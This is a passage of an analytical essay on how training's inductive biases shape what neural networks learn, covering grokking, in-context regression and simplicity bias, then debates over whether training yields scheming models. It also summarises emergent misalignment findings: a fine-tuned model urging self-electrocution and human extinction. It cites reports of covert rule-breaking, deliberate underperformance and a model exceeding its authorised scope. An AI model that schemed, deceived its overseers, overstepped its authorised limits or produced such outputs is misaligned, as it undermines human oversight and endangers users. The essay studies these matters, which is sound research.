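Varma and colleagues explain this by the size of the weights. They suppose that the network can contain two circuits, meaning internal mechanisms that turn inputs into scores for the possible answers. One memorises the training examples and the other computes the general rule. Both can classify every training example correctly. Training minimises

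cross-entropy + (α/2) × (length of the weight vector)²,

where the second term is the penalty on large weights, known as weight decay. Once the answers are right, the network can reduce the cross-entropy further by making its scores larger, but this takes larger weights, which increase the penalty. A circuit is more efficient if it gets the same scores from smaller weights. If the general circuit is more efficient, training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising one, even though every training answer is already correct.

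How strongly the penalty favours the general circuit over the memorising one depends on how scores grow with the length of the weights. Suppose the circuits use separate weights, and memorising needs weights twice as long to get the same score. The network needs a fixed total score, with g coming from the general circuit and m from the memorising one. If scores are proportional to the length of the weights, the penalty is proportional to g² + 4m², which is lowest when g is four times m. In a deeper network, scores can grow with the square of the length. The penalty is then proportional to g + 4m, which is lowest when m = 0, so the memorising circuit disappears. Varma and colleagues prove that a toy model of this sort can end up with either a mixture of circuits or only one.

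Explaining the delay requires the further assumption that training builds the general circuit more slowly. In a simulation where the two circuits developed equally fast, there was no delay. When the general circuit was less efficient, the network never generalised. Varma and colleagues have evidence from earlier work that the general circuit develops slowly, but they list the reason as an open question.

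This is also a loss argument, but the loss includes a penalty on large weights that the developers added. So the account doesn't need a separate assumption that gradient descent favours simple solutions, at least when training uses weight decay.

### What the efficiency account predicted

The efficiency account also has consequences for the amount of data. The general circuit already gives the right answer on any example we add, so its weights can stay the same. The memorising circuit has to store each new example, which takes larger weights. There should therefore be a critical dataset size, below which memorising is more efficient and above which the general rule is. Varma and colleagues derived four predictions from this and tested them on addition with remainders:

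| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| As the dataset grows, memorising needs larger weights for the same scores, but the general rule doesn't | Confirmed, with large differences between random seeds |
| A network that has generalised will go back to memorising if it continues training on a small enough part of the data ("ungrokking"), with a sharp threshold | Confirmed, also on other tasks |
| The strength of weight decay doesn't change the test accuracy after ungrokking | Confirmed |
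| Near the critical size, some networks may settle at a middling test accuracy ("semi-grokking") | Clear in at least 6 of 200 runs |

To test the first prediction, they needed networks with only one of the circuits. They got memorising networks by training on random labels. To get general ones, they trained on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the output came from the known general method.

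Ungrokking is the most impressive of these results. The network had already generalised perfectly, so it gave the right answer on every example in the smaller dataset. Training errors alone therefore gave no reason to expect any change, but the network's test accuracy dropped to nearly zero. Ungrokking also differs from ordinary forgetting, where a network usually loses an old skill while learning something new, because the smaller dataset contained no new examples. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had reported this behaviour before they predicted it.

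The evidence from semi-grokking is weaker. The theory allowed a network to end with either a mixture of solutions or a single one, so it would not have been refuted if every network had ended with a single one. The effect was also hard to find. The researchers trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes, from 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 possible pairs, and only six of the 200 networks were clear cases. One of these ended at 83% test accuracy. Many other networks stayed at a middling accuracy for a long time before generalising fully, and some of the six might have done so too with more training.

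The main objection is that grokking also happens without weight decay, although it takes longer and is often harder to produce. Varma and colleagues concede that their account is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar effect, such as the tendency towards maximum margins that Soudry and colleagues proved for linear classifiers, and that this adds to the effect of weight decay. That would explain why grokking gets slower as weight decay gets weaker, but they did not test this suggestion.

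It is also uncertain how far the account extends beyond such tasks. Addition with remainders seems to have two distinct groups of solutions with nothing in between, which is why the changes are so sharp. A language model uses many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on. Few of them would get perfect training accuracy alone, so their efficiency is harder even to define.

### Learning regression from a prompt

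The grokking experiments compare two solutions that both fit the training data. A preference for simplicity could also lead a network to a solution with a higher training loss. To test this, we need a task where we know the lowest possible loss and which predictor reaches it.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on linear regression. Each prompt has a hidden vector w of eight numbers. The transformer receives up to 16 inputs x, each followed by its target y = w·x + noise, and has to predict each target from the examples before it. This requires working out w from the prompt while the transformer's own weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. During training, w always came from a fixed list of M vectors, which the researchers had drawn from a bell curve.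 They then tested the transformer on vectors that weren't on the list.

One predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. It knows the list, and estimates w as a weighted average of the vectors on it. The weight of each vector is proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors so far)/(2σ²)),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. We can call this the memorising predictor, because it has to store the list. The other is ridge regression, which estimates w as

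(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X contains the inputs so far, y their targets, and I is the identity matrix. This is the best predictor when w can be any vector from the bell curve. It doesn't need the list.

An example in which w is a single number shows the difference. Suppose the training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the first example is x = 1, y = 0.5. The memorising predictor gives w = 1 a weight of 98% and estimates 0.96. Ridge regression estimates 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. If the next 15 examples are the same, the memorising predictor's estimate approaches 1, while ridge regression's reaches 0.49. The memorising predictor is better on the training tasks, but it can never learn a task with w = 0.5.

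The plain loss argument predicts that a well-trained transformer will act like the memorising predictor for any finite M. Raventós and colleagues found this only for short lists. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the memorising predictor's loss and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it moved towards ridge regression much faster than the memorising predictor does. When trained on 32,768 tasks, it did as well as ridge regression even on vectors halfway between two training tasks, and its loss on the training tasks was higher than the best possible.

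More training didn't always bring these transformers closer to the memorising predictor. More training data did so with lists of between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, but somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks the trend reversed, and more data from the same list made them more like ridge regression. For a smaller transformer, this threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and it didn't change when training lasted four times as long.

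Another possible explanation is that the transformer stores the list imprecisely. The researchers tested this with a version of the memorising predictor that blurs each vector on the list, with the amount of blur chosen to work best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this predictor. Making the small transformer larger raised the threshold. Stronger weight decay lowered it, though it also made predictions worse. We'd expect both effects on the threshold if complex solutions carry a penalty that is smaller in a larger network.

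### Predicting the switch from loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this idea into a formula. They treat the transformer's output as a weighted average of the memorising predictor and the general one, which for regression is ridge regression. After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

γ × N^(1 − α) × ΔL − log 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β).

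The first term is the evidence for memorising. ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks, and this advantage counts for more as training continues. The second term is the penalty for complexity. K_mem and K_gen are estimates of the length of each predictor's shortest description, which Wurgaft and colleagues got by compressing its code and data with standard compression programs and taking the smallest result. The numbers α, β and γ have to be fitted.

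A longer list of tasks affects both terms. It takes more space to store, so K_mem goes up. It also covers the possible tasks more densely, so the general predictor loses less by ignoring it and ΔL goes down. Early in training N is small, so the penalty dominates and the transformer generalises. As N grows, the evidence can outweigh the penalty, and the transformer switches to memorising. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the time of the switch:

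N* = (complexity term/(γ × ΔL))^(1/(1 − α)).

If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term and halving ΔL would multiply the switch time by 16. So the formula predicts that the switch time grows faster than the number of tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three numbers to a transformer's predictions for some combinations of training length and number of tasks, then tested the formula on other combinations. They repeated this with different network widths, prompt lengths and task dimensions. They also did the same for transformers trained to estimate the mix of coloured balls in an urn and for transformers trained to classify items from labelled examples. In regression, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on average, without using their weights.

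In further tests on the urn task, the switch was sharpest where the formula put the log-odds at zero, and the time before the switch grew faster than the number of tasks, as predicted. For the largest numbers of tasks measured, the switch came later than the formula predicted.

This is good evidence that the trade-off exists, and some of the predictions came before the measurements. But nobody could have used the formula to predict what a new network would do before training it. The researchers had to supply the two candidate predictors and fit the strength of the complexity penalty to transformers they had already trained. The penalty was also weaker for wider networks, which memorised more. The main comparisons used prompts from the training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues list extending the model to new tasks as future work.

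They also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about long lists of tasks. With long lists in the urn task, their transformers still drifted slowly towards memorising, whereas Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold more training only brings a transformer closer to ridge regression. The two findings might be compatible if the regression transformers would have switched to memorising long after the experiments ended, since the formula allows the time to approach infinity as ΔL approaches zero. But the tasks were different, and four times as much training showed no sign of a switch.

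These transformers generalise first and memorise later, which is the reverse of grokking, where networks that learn addition memorise first. We can explain both orders. In the regression task, memorising the list gives a lower loss than the general method, so more training favours memorising. In the addition task, both methods fit the training examples, but the general one needs smaller weights. However, someone who knew only that networks favour simple solutions could not have predicted either order.

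### Simplicity depends on the representation

One objection is that any rule can be simple in a suitable language. If a programming language had a single command for "go right unless it's Tuesday", that rule would have a very short description. Measuring simplicity by weight size has the same problem. If we multiply the coin signal in the corridor by ten, the agent can follow the coin with a weight one-tenth as large, although the task hasn't changed.

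When simplicity is measured by description length, the standard reply is that the choice of language can't matter too much. A program in one language also works in another if we put a translator in front of it, so changing language adds at most the length of the translator. This helps when two rules differ greatly in length, as a long enough list of memorised answers and a short program for addition do, but not much when they differ by a few hundred bits and the translator takes thousands. Many of the questions people ask about AI systems, such as whether "be honest" is simpler than "seem honest", could easily involve differences that small.

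A better reply is to measure simplicity by a property of the network, such as the size of its weights or the learning coefficient. The representation is then no longer arbitrary, because the architecture and the encoding of the inputs determine it. But we have to know how the network represents each rule, which we usually can't work out in advance. We may end up calling whatever the network learned "simple" because the network learned it, and then the argument would fit any result and predict nothing.

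The experiments above avoid this because the researchers measured simplicity separately from the outcome they wanted to explain. Varma and colleagues measured the efficiency of each circuit in networks that contained only that circuit. Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data for the two predictors without looking at the transformer. They still see a crucial weakness in how their model links short programs to solutions that are easy for a transformer, since the exponent β has to account for every difference between program length and ease for the transformer. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, Carroll and others derived a similar trade-off using the learning coefficient, which fits the architecture better, but could only test the trade-off qualitatively because they couldn't calculate the coefficient for the two predictors.

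### When the simplest feature is a proxy

Even if training favours simple solutions, the simplest one may not be what the developers wanted. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) argues that networks can rely so heavily on a simple feature that they ignore more complex ones that predict the answer equally well or better.

The mathematics of learning order shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct output y is 1 or −1, and two signals both reveal it in training. The stronger signal equals y and the weaker one equals y/2. If we train a one-layer network from zero on the squared error, the strong signal eventually provides 80% of the output and the weak one 20%. Now suppose each signal passes through two weights in turn, and the product of each pair of weights starts at 0.001. Each product grows at a rate proportional to its current size and to the strength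 of its signal, so by the time the weak signal's product has grown by a factor of k, the strong signal's has grown by a factor of k². When the error reaches zero, the strong signal provides about 98% of the output and the weak one less than 2%.

Both networks fit the training data perfectly. If the strong signal is a proxy and the weak one is what the developers intended, the second layer has turned a moderate reliance on the proxy into an almost complete one. Reliance on the weak signal stays small because fitting the strong one has already removed the error that would have increased it.

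Developers can add examples where the two signals disagree, and a small share of these is sometimes enough, as in CoinRun. The simple solution is also often the intended one, as in the addition task, but this depends on the task. Levine similarly points out that nothing in the theory guarantees that the solution with the lowest learning coefficient does what the developers intended, rather than something that only looks the same in training.

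### Problems where no regulariser explains the choice

The amended argument also assumes that gradient descent has some consistent preference. We can express such a preference as a regulariser, a function that assigns a penalty to every setting of the weights. Among solutions with equally low loss, gradient descent would then pick one with a low penalty. *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (2020) constructs problems in which gradient descent does not do this.

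The basic construction needs only two weights, which start at (0, 0), and two different loss functions. The first loss is ½(w2 − 1)², which is zero whenever w2 = 1. Gradient descent goes straight up and stops at (0, 1). The second loss is zero whenever w2 = 1 and w1 is at least zero, but it slopes diagonally near the starting point. It equals half the smallest value of

p² + pq + q²

over the points in its zero set, where p and q are the horizontal and vertical distances (with their signs) from that point to the current weights. At first the closest point by this measure is (0, 1), and the slope pushes the weights to the right as well as up. Later the closest point is further along the line, and the slope becomes vertical. With very small steps, the weights end up at about (0.19, 1).

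Both end points have zero loss under both functions, so if gradient descent always picked the zero-loss point with the lowest penalty, (0, 1) and (0.19, 1) would have the same penalty. But many standard regularisers, including the squared length of the weights, are strongly convex, so the midpoint between two points with equal penalties has a lower penalty than either. That midpoint also has zero loss under both functions, so gradient descent should have chosen it over the end points it reached. The paper extends this to nearly any fixed regulariser by constructing a problem in which gradient descent chooses one solution even though another has a lower penalty and no higher loss.

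The paper also lets r depend on the source of the data, though not on the particular sample, because what counts as simple for images may differ from what counts as simple for text. It constructs a source for which stochastic gradient descent picks almost arbitrarily from a very large set of solutions. For any r, so many solutions have loss and penalty at least as low as the chosen one's that being among them doesn't guarantee good results on new data. Yet stochastic gradient descent provably does well on new data in these problems, so its success there needs another explanation.

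These are artificial convex problems, and the paper doesn't claim that image classifiers or language models behave this way. For linear classifiers on separable data, the maximum-margin result does explain which solution gradient descent selects. A preference for simplicity can therefore hold in one setting and fail in another, so anyone who uses it as a premise has to show that it holds for the kind of network and data in question.

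## The counting, simplicity and speed arguments about scheming

A schemer behaves well in training, so it can have the same training loss as a model with the intended goal. To predict which model training will produce, we therefore need a premise about inductive bias. Varma and colleagues could measure the efficiency of each circuit separately in small networks that did addition. Nobody knows how to do that for a scheming goal and an intended one, so the debate has mostly relied on general arguments about how many such goals there are, how simple they are and how much computation they need.

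In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines a schemer fairly narrowly as a model that tries to score well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Such a model must understand that it is in training and have a goal that extends beyond the current episode, which is roughly the period over which training pushes it to do well. Scoring well must also be a good way of gaining power. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than humans and was trained with standard methods. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

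### The counting argument

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode. Carlsmith compares four kinds of model that would score well:

| Kind of model | What it wants | Why it collects coins in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins in this episode | That is its goal |
| Misgeneralised model | Something that goes closely with coins in training | Pursuing it also brings in the coins |
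| Reward seeker | Reward in this episode | Coins bring reward |
| Schemer | Almost anything in the long run | A good score now helps it gain power later |

The counting argument then runs as follows:

1. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well.
2. A schemer can score well with any of a very wide range of long-term goals, provided that scheming works as a strategy.
3. So there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers.
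4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The condition in premise 2 may not hold. In the usual story, the model scores well so that training won't change its goals. But training keeps adjusting the weights after the model starts doing this, and Carlsmith thinks those adjustments might well change the goals too. If every long-term goal leads to the same good behaviour, the loss also doesn't favour keeping any particular one, so the goal could drift. A model that expected this would have less reason to scheme.

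The step from 3 to 4 is also doubtful, and Carlsmith doesn't rely on it. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a working car, but factories can build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. He also compares the problem to guessing where someone called Bob had dinner. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is only weak evidence that he ate Chinese food, because he may prefer Mexican.

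He adds a numerical example in which there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming one. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome this ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. However, the steps help only if something about them favours non-schemers, and the loss doesn't favour either a schemer or a saint when their outputs are identical.

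Carlsmith therefore prefers the "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still score well, so we should take the possibility of scheming seriously unless we have a strong reason to think that training avoids it. He calls this version unprincipled and informal, but it is the one he finds persuasive.

### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that training will find a function that overfits. More functions overfit than generalise, because a network that overfits can do almost anything on new data, while one that does well there has to compute a fairly specific function.

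One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the training examples. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gives the right sum for at least half of the remaining pairs. Networks do generalise on this task, which we would never see if every function were equally likely.

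Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each outcome when we have no reason to favour any of them. But the resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Schemers get nearly all the probability if we divide the outcomes by long-term goal, 25% if we divide them into the four kinds of model in the table, and 50% if we divide them into "schemes" and "doesn't scheme".

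*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same objection using Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw a random chord across a circle of radius 1 and want the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we say how we choose the chord. The chord is longer than the side if it passes within 1/2 of the centre. If we pick its two end points at random, the probability is 1/3. If we pick its distance from the centre at random, the probability is 1/2. If we pick its midpoint at random within the circle, the probability is 1/4, because the inner circle of radius 1/2 has a quarter of the area.

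This objection to the strict argument is convincing, but its effect on the hazy one is less clear. In reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith extended his restaurant example. Suppose we learn that Bob went golfing last week, although his city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting would have misled us about his leisure activities, but that hardly seems a reason to be confident that he avoided the Chinese restaurants. Similarly, someone who knew nothing about neural networks would have been right to take overfitting seriously before seeing the results. Carlsmith also asked what should replace indifference in ordinary cases. If one of 1,000 townspeople is a murderer and we know nothing else, most of us would give each a low probability of guilt, even though nobody designed the town to behave like a fair die.

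I find it hard to fault this as a defence of being uncertain. -- 

The counting argument justifies taking scheming seriously, but it doesn't support any particular probability, and it loses its force once we have real evidence about what training favours.

Another reply is that networks avoid overfitting only because researchers spent decades looking for methods that generalise and dropped those that didn't. On this view, image classifiers succeeded because that long search had a clear test of success, and nobody can run a comparable search for non-schemers because schemers pass the tests. Liu and colleagues provide some support for this reply, as they made ordinary training generalise badly just by changing the starting weights. But good generalisation can't depend on one particular optimiser, since Huang and colleagues got it with 13 different training methods.

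### What would have to be counted

The most important reply in the discussion of the essay came from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, whose 2022 talk is one of the main sources of the counting argument. He said the argument should count algorithms, not functions. Simple functions occupy more parameter volume, so a count of weight settings can favour generalisation even though most functions overfit. In his view, any way of counting that predicts overfitting is a bad model of neural networks.

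We can make this precise by supposing that training acts like a random draw among high-scoring networks. The odds of getting a schemer are then

(N_s/N_n) × (v_s/v_n),

where N_s and N_n are the numbers of scheming and non-scheming goals that lead to a high score, and v_s and v_n are the average parameter volumes for a goal of each kind. The counting argument concerns only the first ratio. With 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal, the odds still fall to about one in a million if the average scheming goal has 2^120 times less volume.

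In the addition task, bad functions were an enormous majority, so differences in volume must have outweighed their number. The overfitting example therefore shows that the second ratio can matter far more than the first, but it doesn't show which goals the second ratio favours.

Alex Turner, another critic, who has himself published theorems based on counting, came to much the same conclusion. A repaired argument would have to estimate what volume of parameter space leads to scheming, taking into account how many ways the architecture can implement the same behaviour. He considers this much harder than counting functions. He limited his criticism to models that are pretrained and then lightly trained on human feedback, so it doesn't cover models that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents, which are now common.

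Hubinger accepted that the right sort of argument would be a count based on very wide random networks, the approximation Mingard and colleagues used for digits. But he said it was hard to draw conclusions about deception from such low-level properties. Both sides therefore roughly agree on what to count, but nobody has done the count. Even a good count would apply only as far as training resembles a random draw, and for a fine-tuned model the relevant volume of parameter space would be near the pretrained weights.

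### Whether a model has a slot for its goal

Counting goals also assumes that a model has a goal separate from the rest of its behaviour. Belrose and Pope consider a possible defence of the principle of indifference from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply it only to the most fundamental variables in an explanation. If goals explain behaviour, we could then spread our uncertainty evenly over goals without doing so over functions, and the comparison with overfitting would fail.

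They answer that goals aren't fundamental. A network learns many habits that depend on the context, and "goal" is our summary of them. Even an explicit objective inside a system may describe its behaviour badly. Their example is a hospital planner in which a language model proposes N operation plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With a very large N, we would expect the planner to find plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever without operating, rather than to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

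This is a good argument against assuming that models have a separate slot into which training could put any goal, but a weaker one against scheming itself. As Carlsmith replied, people sometimes book a flight to New York because they have the explicit goal of going there, and a model that plans in a similar way could have goals in the sense that scheming requires. Whether training produces such models is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a chatbot and an agent that works on long projects.

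### The simplicity argument

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) explains the simplicity argument with three people who would all follow the Bible perfectly. Christ does so because he has the same values as God, Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, and Pascal, who corresponds to the schemer, because he is afraid of hell. There is only one way to be Christ and there are a few ways to be Luther, but there are a great many ways to be Pascal because he can care about anything.

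Hubinger then splits a model into a world model, a procedure for finding good plans, and a goal. He assumes that every kind of model needs roughly the same world model and planning procedure, so their lengths differ only because of their goals. A saint has to contain the whole intended goal, which may be complicated, while a schemer needs only the simplest possible long-term goal. As the intended goal gets more complicated, the schemer should eventually become the simplest model that scores well.

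Counting and simplicity are closely related. Suppose every program is n bits long. If a behaviour needs only K particular bits, the other n − K can take any values, so 2^(n − K) programs have that behaviour. Needing one bit fewer doubles that number. In the comments on the Belrose and Pope essay, one defender of the counting argument concludes that a sensible count is just a preference for simplicity in another form, and so doesn't predict overfitting. Another commenter asks what counting adds once we weight every goal by its simplicity. It seems to add little beyond the observation that schemers have more goals to choose from.

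Carlsmith accepts that observation but thinks the saving is tiny. Any capable model, including a schemer, has to represent concepts such as honesty and reward, so the saint needs extra weights only to connect such a concept to its motivation. If the world model contains 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them. At one weight per bit, that is 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights.

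Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on why simplicity matters. If simpler goals help only by freeing up weights for other uses, a saving of 50 bits frees up too few to matter. But if training acts like a random draw over programs, the same saving makes the schemer about 10^15 times more likely. Carlsmith distinguishes between these two roles for simplicity and finds the first more convincing, but the arguments about goals don't settle which one applies. Hubinger thinks a disadvantage of 10 bits would be manageable, while 10,000 might require developers to fundamentally change how they train models. He doesn't claim to know which is closer to the truth.

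Belrose and Pope object that "simple" often just means "likely", in which case the argument is circular. They offer another parody, in which a network fits the training data and gives a constant answer everywhere else. This looks simpler than generalising, but networks don't do it. The parody is less convincing than the one about counting, because a program that follows one rule on the training examples and another elsewhere also has to specify where to switch, which adds complexity.

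They argue that what we know about inductive bias counts against scheming. Networks behave partly like collections of shallow networks, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult, and training tends to produce functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly. A schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when subtle clues suggest it could escape. These points have some weight, but language models already change their answers completely when one word in a question changes, and models that write out their reasoning can follow much longer chains than a single pass through the network allows.

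### The speed argument

Scheming takes extra reasoning. According to Carlsmith, a schemer has to work out that a good score serves its long-term goal, and it has to keep checking whether it could get away with an escape. If it also secretly undermines its developers' work, it has to keep its cover story consistent. Training is less likely to produce a schemer if it favours models that need less computation, or if the extra reasoning lowers the score.

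He makes a rough comparison for a network with 1,000 layers that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, it uses 0.1% of them. To estimate the benefit of a simpler goal, he supposes that 1% of the network's trillion weights store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes a million weights, so a schemer that needed one fewer concept would save 0.0001% of the weights. He concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

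These percentages measure different things, and nobody has established how much computation is equivalent to one weight. The reasoning could also slow the model much less if the model does it in parallel with its main task, or remembers its decision instead of repeating it. Carlsmith warns that the effects of simplicity and speed could both be too small to matter unless training optimises very hard. He considers the computation spent constantly checking for a chance to escape a bigger concern than the computation for the initial decision, at least for models that aren't far beyond human level and have to avoid traps set by their developers.

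Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but doubts that developers can make use of this. His evidence is double descent, in which test performance gets worse as models grow to the point where they just fit the training data, then improves again as they grow further. In his example, the smallest translation models that fitted the training data had the worst test loss. He takes this to mean that a strong preference for less computation generalises badly, so competitive developers will avoid it. But that result concerns models with barely enough capacity for their data, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a mild penalty on unnecessary reasoning in a large model. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* also disputes Hubinger's view of the speed preference.

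So the speed argument gives some reason to expect fewer schemers than simplicity alone would suggest, but the size of this effect is unknown, and so is the direction of the total effect as a result.

### Arguments about the path of training

The counting, simplicity and speed arguments all compare finished models. Hubinger also gives an argument for the case where the order of learning matters. In this argument, the model first learns proxies, such as going right when the aim is to get a coin. Meanwhile it learns about the world, and eventually about its own training. The model then contains information about what scores well that its proxies don't use, so gradient descent can lower the loss by connecting that information to the model's actions.

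One way to do this is to replace the proxies with a direct reference to what the developers want. Hubinger thinks this is difficult to get exactly right, much as a duckling that follows the first thing it sees may end up following a person instead of its mother. The other way is to turn the existing proxies into long-term goals. The model's ordinary planning then leads it to act as though it shared the developers' goals. He thinks this change is smaller and has a larger immediate benefit, so gradient descent would tend to find it first.

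A problem for this argument is that gradient descent takes small steps, and each one has to improve the score. A slight interest in coins beyond the current episode may not do that until it is strong enough to make the model perform well in training for the sake of later coins. Before the model understands its training, such an interest is a disadvantage whenever it leads the model to give up reward now. Carlsmith raises both problems. Pretraining teaches a model about training early, as Hubinger's story requires, but it also teaches concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, which should make a direct reference to the intended goal easier to learn.

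### What current models show

The most relevant experiments look for behaviour that a schemer might show. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's reasoning models, including o3, to consider written rules against scheming before acting. This training reduced o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% across 26 tests that differed from the training tasks.

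The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. This awareness made covert actions less common, so the researchers couldn't rule out that it caused some of the improvement.

In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters described a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. That is a serious failure for a system that acts on its own, but a model can exceed its authority without any long-term plan. It may have learned that finishing the task matters more than the limits on how to do it, or it may have misunderstood those limits.

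The results on covert actions are ambiguous for a similar reason. A schemer might act covertly, but so might a model that pursues a high score or copies behaviour from its training text. The drop to 0.4% could simply mean that the training worked, but it also fits Hubinger's 2022 prediction that if developers caught a deceptive model and trained it to stop, it would probably get better at hiding its deception.

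Finding a confirmed schemer would show that scheming is possible, but not which argument had correctly predicted it. To separate the arguments, we would need to know what the schemers wanted and how this changed with training, not only how often they misbehaved. Carlsmith notes that if a strong preference for simplicity produced them, we might expect them to have the simplest possible long-term goal, even one unrelated to the training task, such as maximising hydrogen after training on gold coins. Hubinger's story about proxies suggests goals left over from training, such as collecting gold things for ever. If speed matters, scheming should become rarer when developers penalise extra reasoning more heavily while keeping the task and the data the same.

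## Predicted and observed effects of fine-tuning on narrow data

Predictions about what fine-tuning does to a chatbot are much easier to test than predictions about scheming, because researchers can choose the training examples, measure the loss on them, and compare the model's answers to unrelated questions before and after fine-tuning. One surprising result is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow domain starts to behave harmfully in many others.

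### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and others discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the model's answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make money fast, and argued for wiping out humanity. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) notes that insecure code causes less misalignment when the examples present it as educational.

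All the training examples were coding tasks, so low loss alone didn't determine how the model would answer other questions. Most people would still have expected normal answers, because the original model gave them.

Experts surveyed before publication failed to predict the result. Recording predictions in advance is valuable because people tend to find a result obvious once they know it. However, the survey tested the experts' intuitions, not a worked-out argument about which behaviour would have the lowest loss.

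### Forcing a model to learn only the narrow task

In July 2025, Soligo, Turner and others investigated why training finds the broad solution. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Afterwards it gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data was a poor way to keep the harm within medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. Eliminating the misaligned answers took about 12 good examples for every bad one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had hardly learned the narrow task.

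The researchers therefore penalised changes on other subjects directly. Training minimised

cross-entropy on bad medical advice + c × divergence from the original model on other subjects,

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' token probabilities, and c sets the strength of the penalty. This produced models that gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to general ones, so a narrow solution does exist.

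With a small c, a model's misalignment could look narrow when it wasn't. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions until the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made to it. With a larger c, scaling up the changes no longer produced such answers, and the researchers used these models for their comparison.

The comparison of narrow and broad solutions covered three kinds of fine-tuning, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. The simplest was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that the model adds to its internal activations whatever the subject. The other two were LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, one of rank 1 and one of rank 32. LoRA keeps the original table of weights fixed and adds the product of two much thinner tables to it. With rank 1, these are a single column and a single row, so changing a table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights takes 10,000 trainable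 numbers instead of 25 million.

### How the narrow and broad solutions compared

The researchers first measured efficiency, in the sense Varma and colleagues had used for circuits in small networks. They multiplied each learned change by a range of factors and recorded the training loss for each. The narrow solutions usually needed larger changes to reach their lowest loss. The broad solution had the lower loss on the medical examples even when both kinds were scaled to their best size.

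They then tested how well each solution survives noise. They replaced the learned change x with

√(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y,

where y is noise at right angles to x. With ε = 0.6, for example, the result keeps 80% of the original change. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the broad one.

The most direct test was to start from a narrow solution, remove the penalty, and continue training on the bad medical advice. Both the steering vectors and the adapters went back to the broad solution.

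The narrow models had trained on a different objective, so we would expect them to do somewhat worse on the medical examples alone, and comparing their losses with those of the broad models could be unfair. Continuing to train them without the penalty partly answers this objection. If an equally good narrow solution had been close by, training could have settled there, but instead it led to broad misalignment.

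The broad solution's output probabilities diverged about twice as far from the original model's as the narrow solution's did, on medical questions as well as general ones. Someone who expected fine-tuning to change the model as little as possible would have been wrong about its outputs but roughly right about its weights. This may help to explain why people guessed wrong, since they probably think of a chatbot's outputs when they imagine a small change to it.

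### Why the broad solution might have a lower loss

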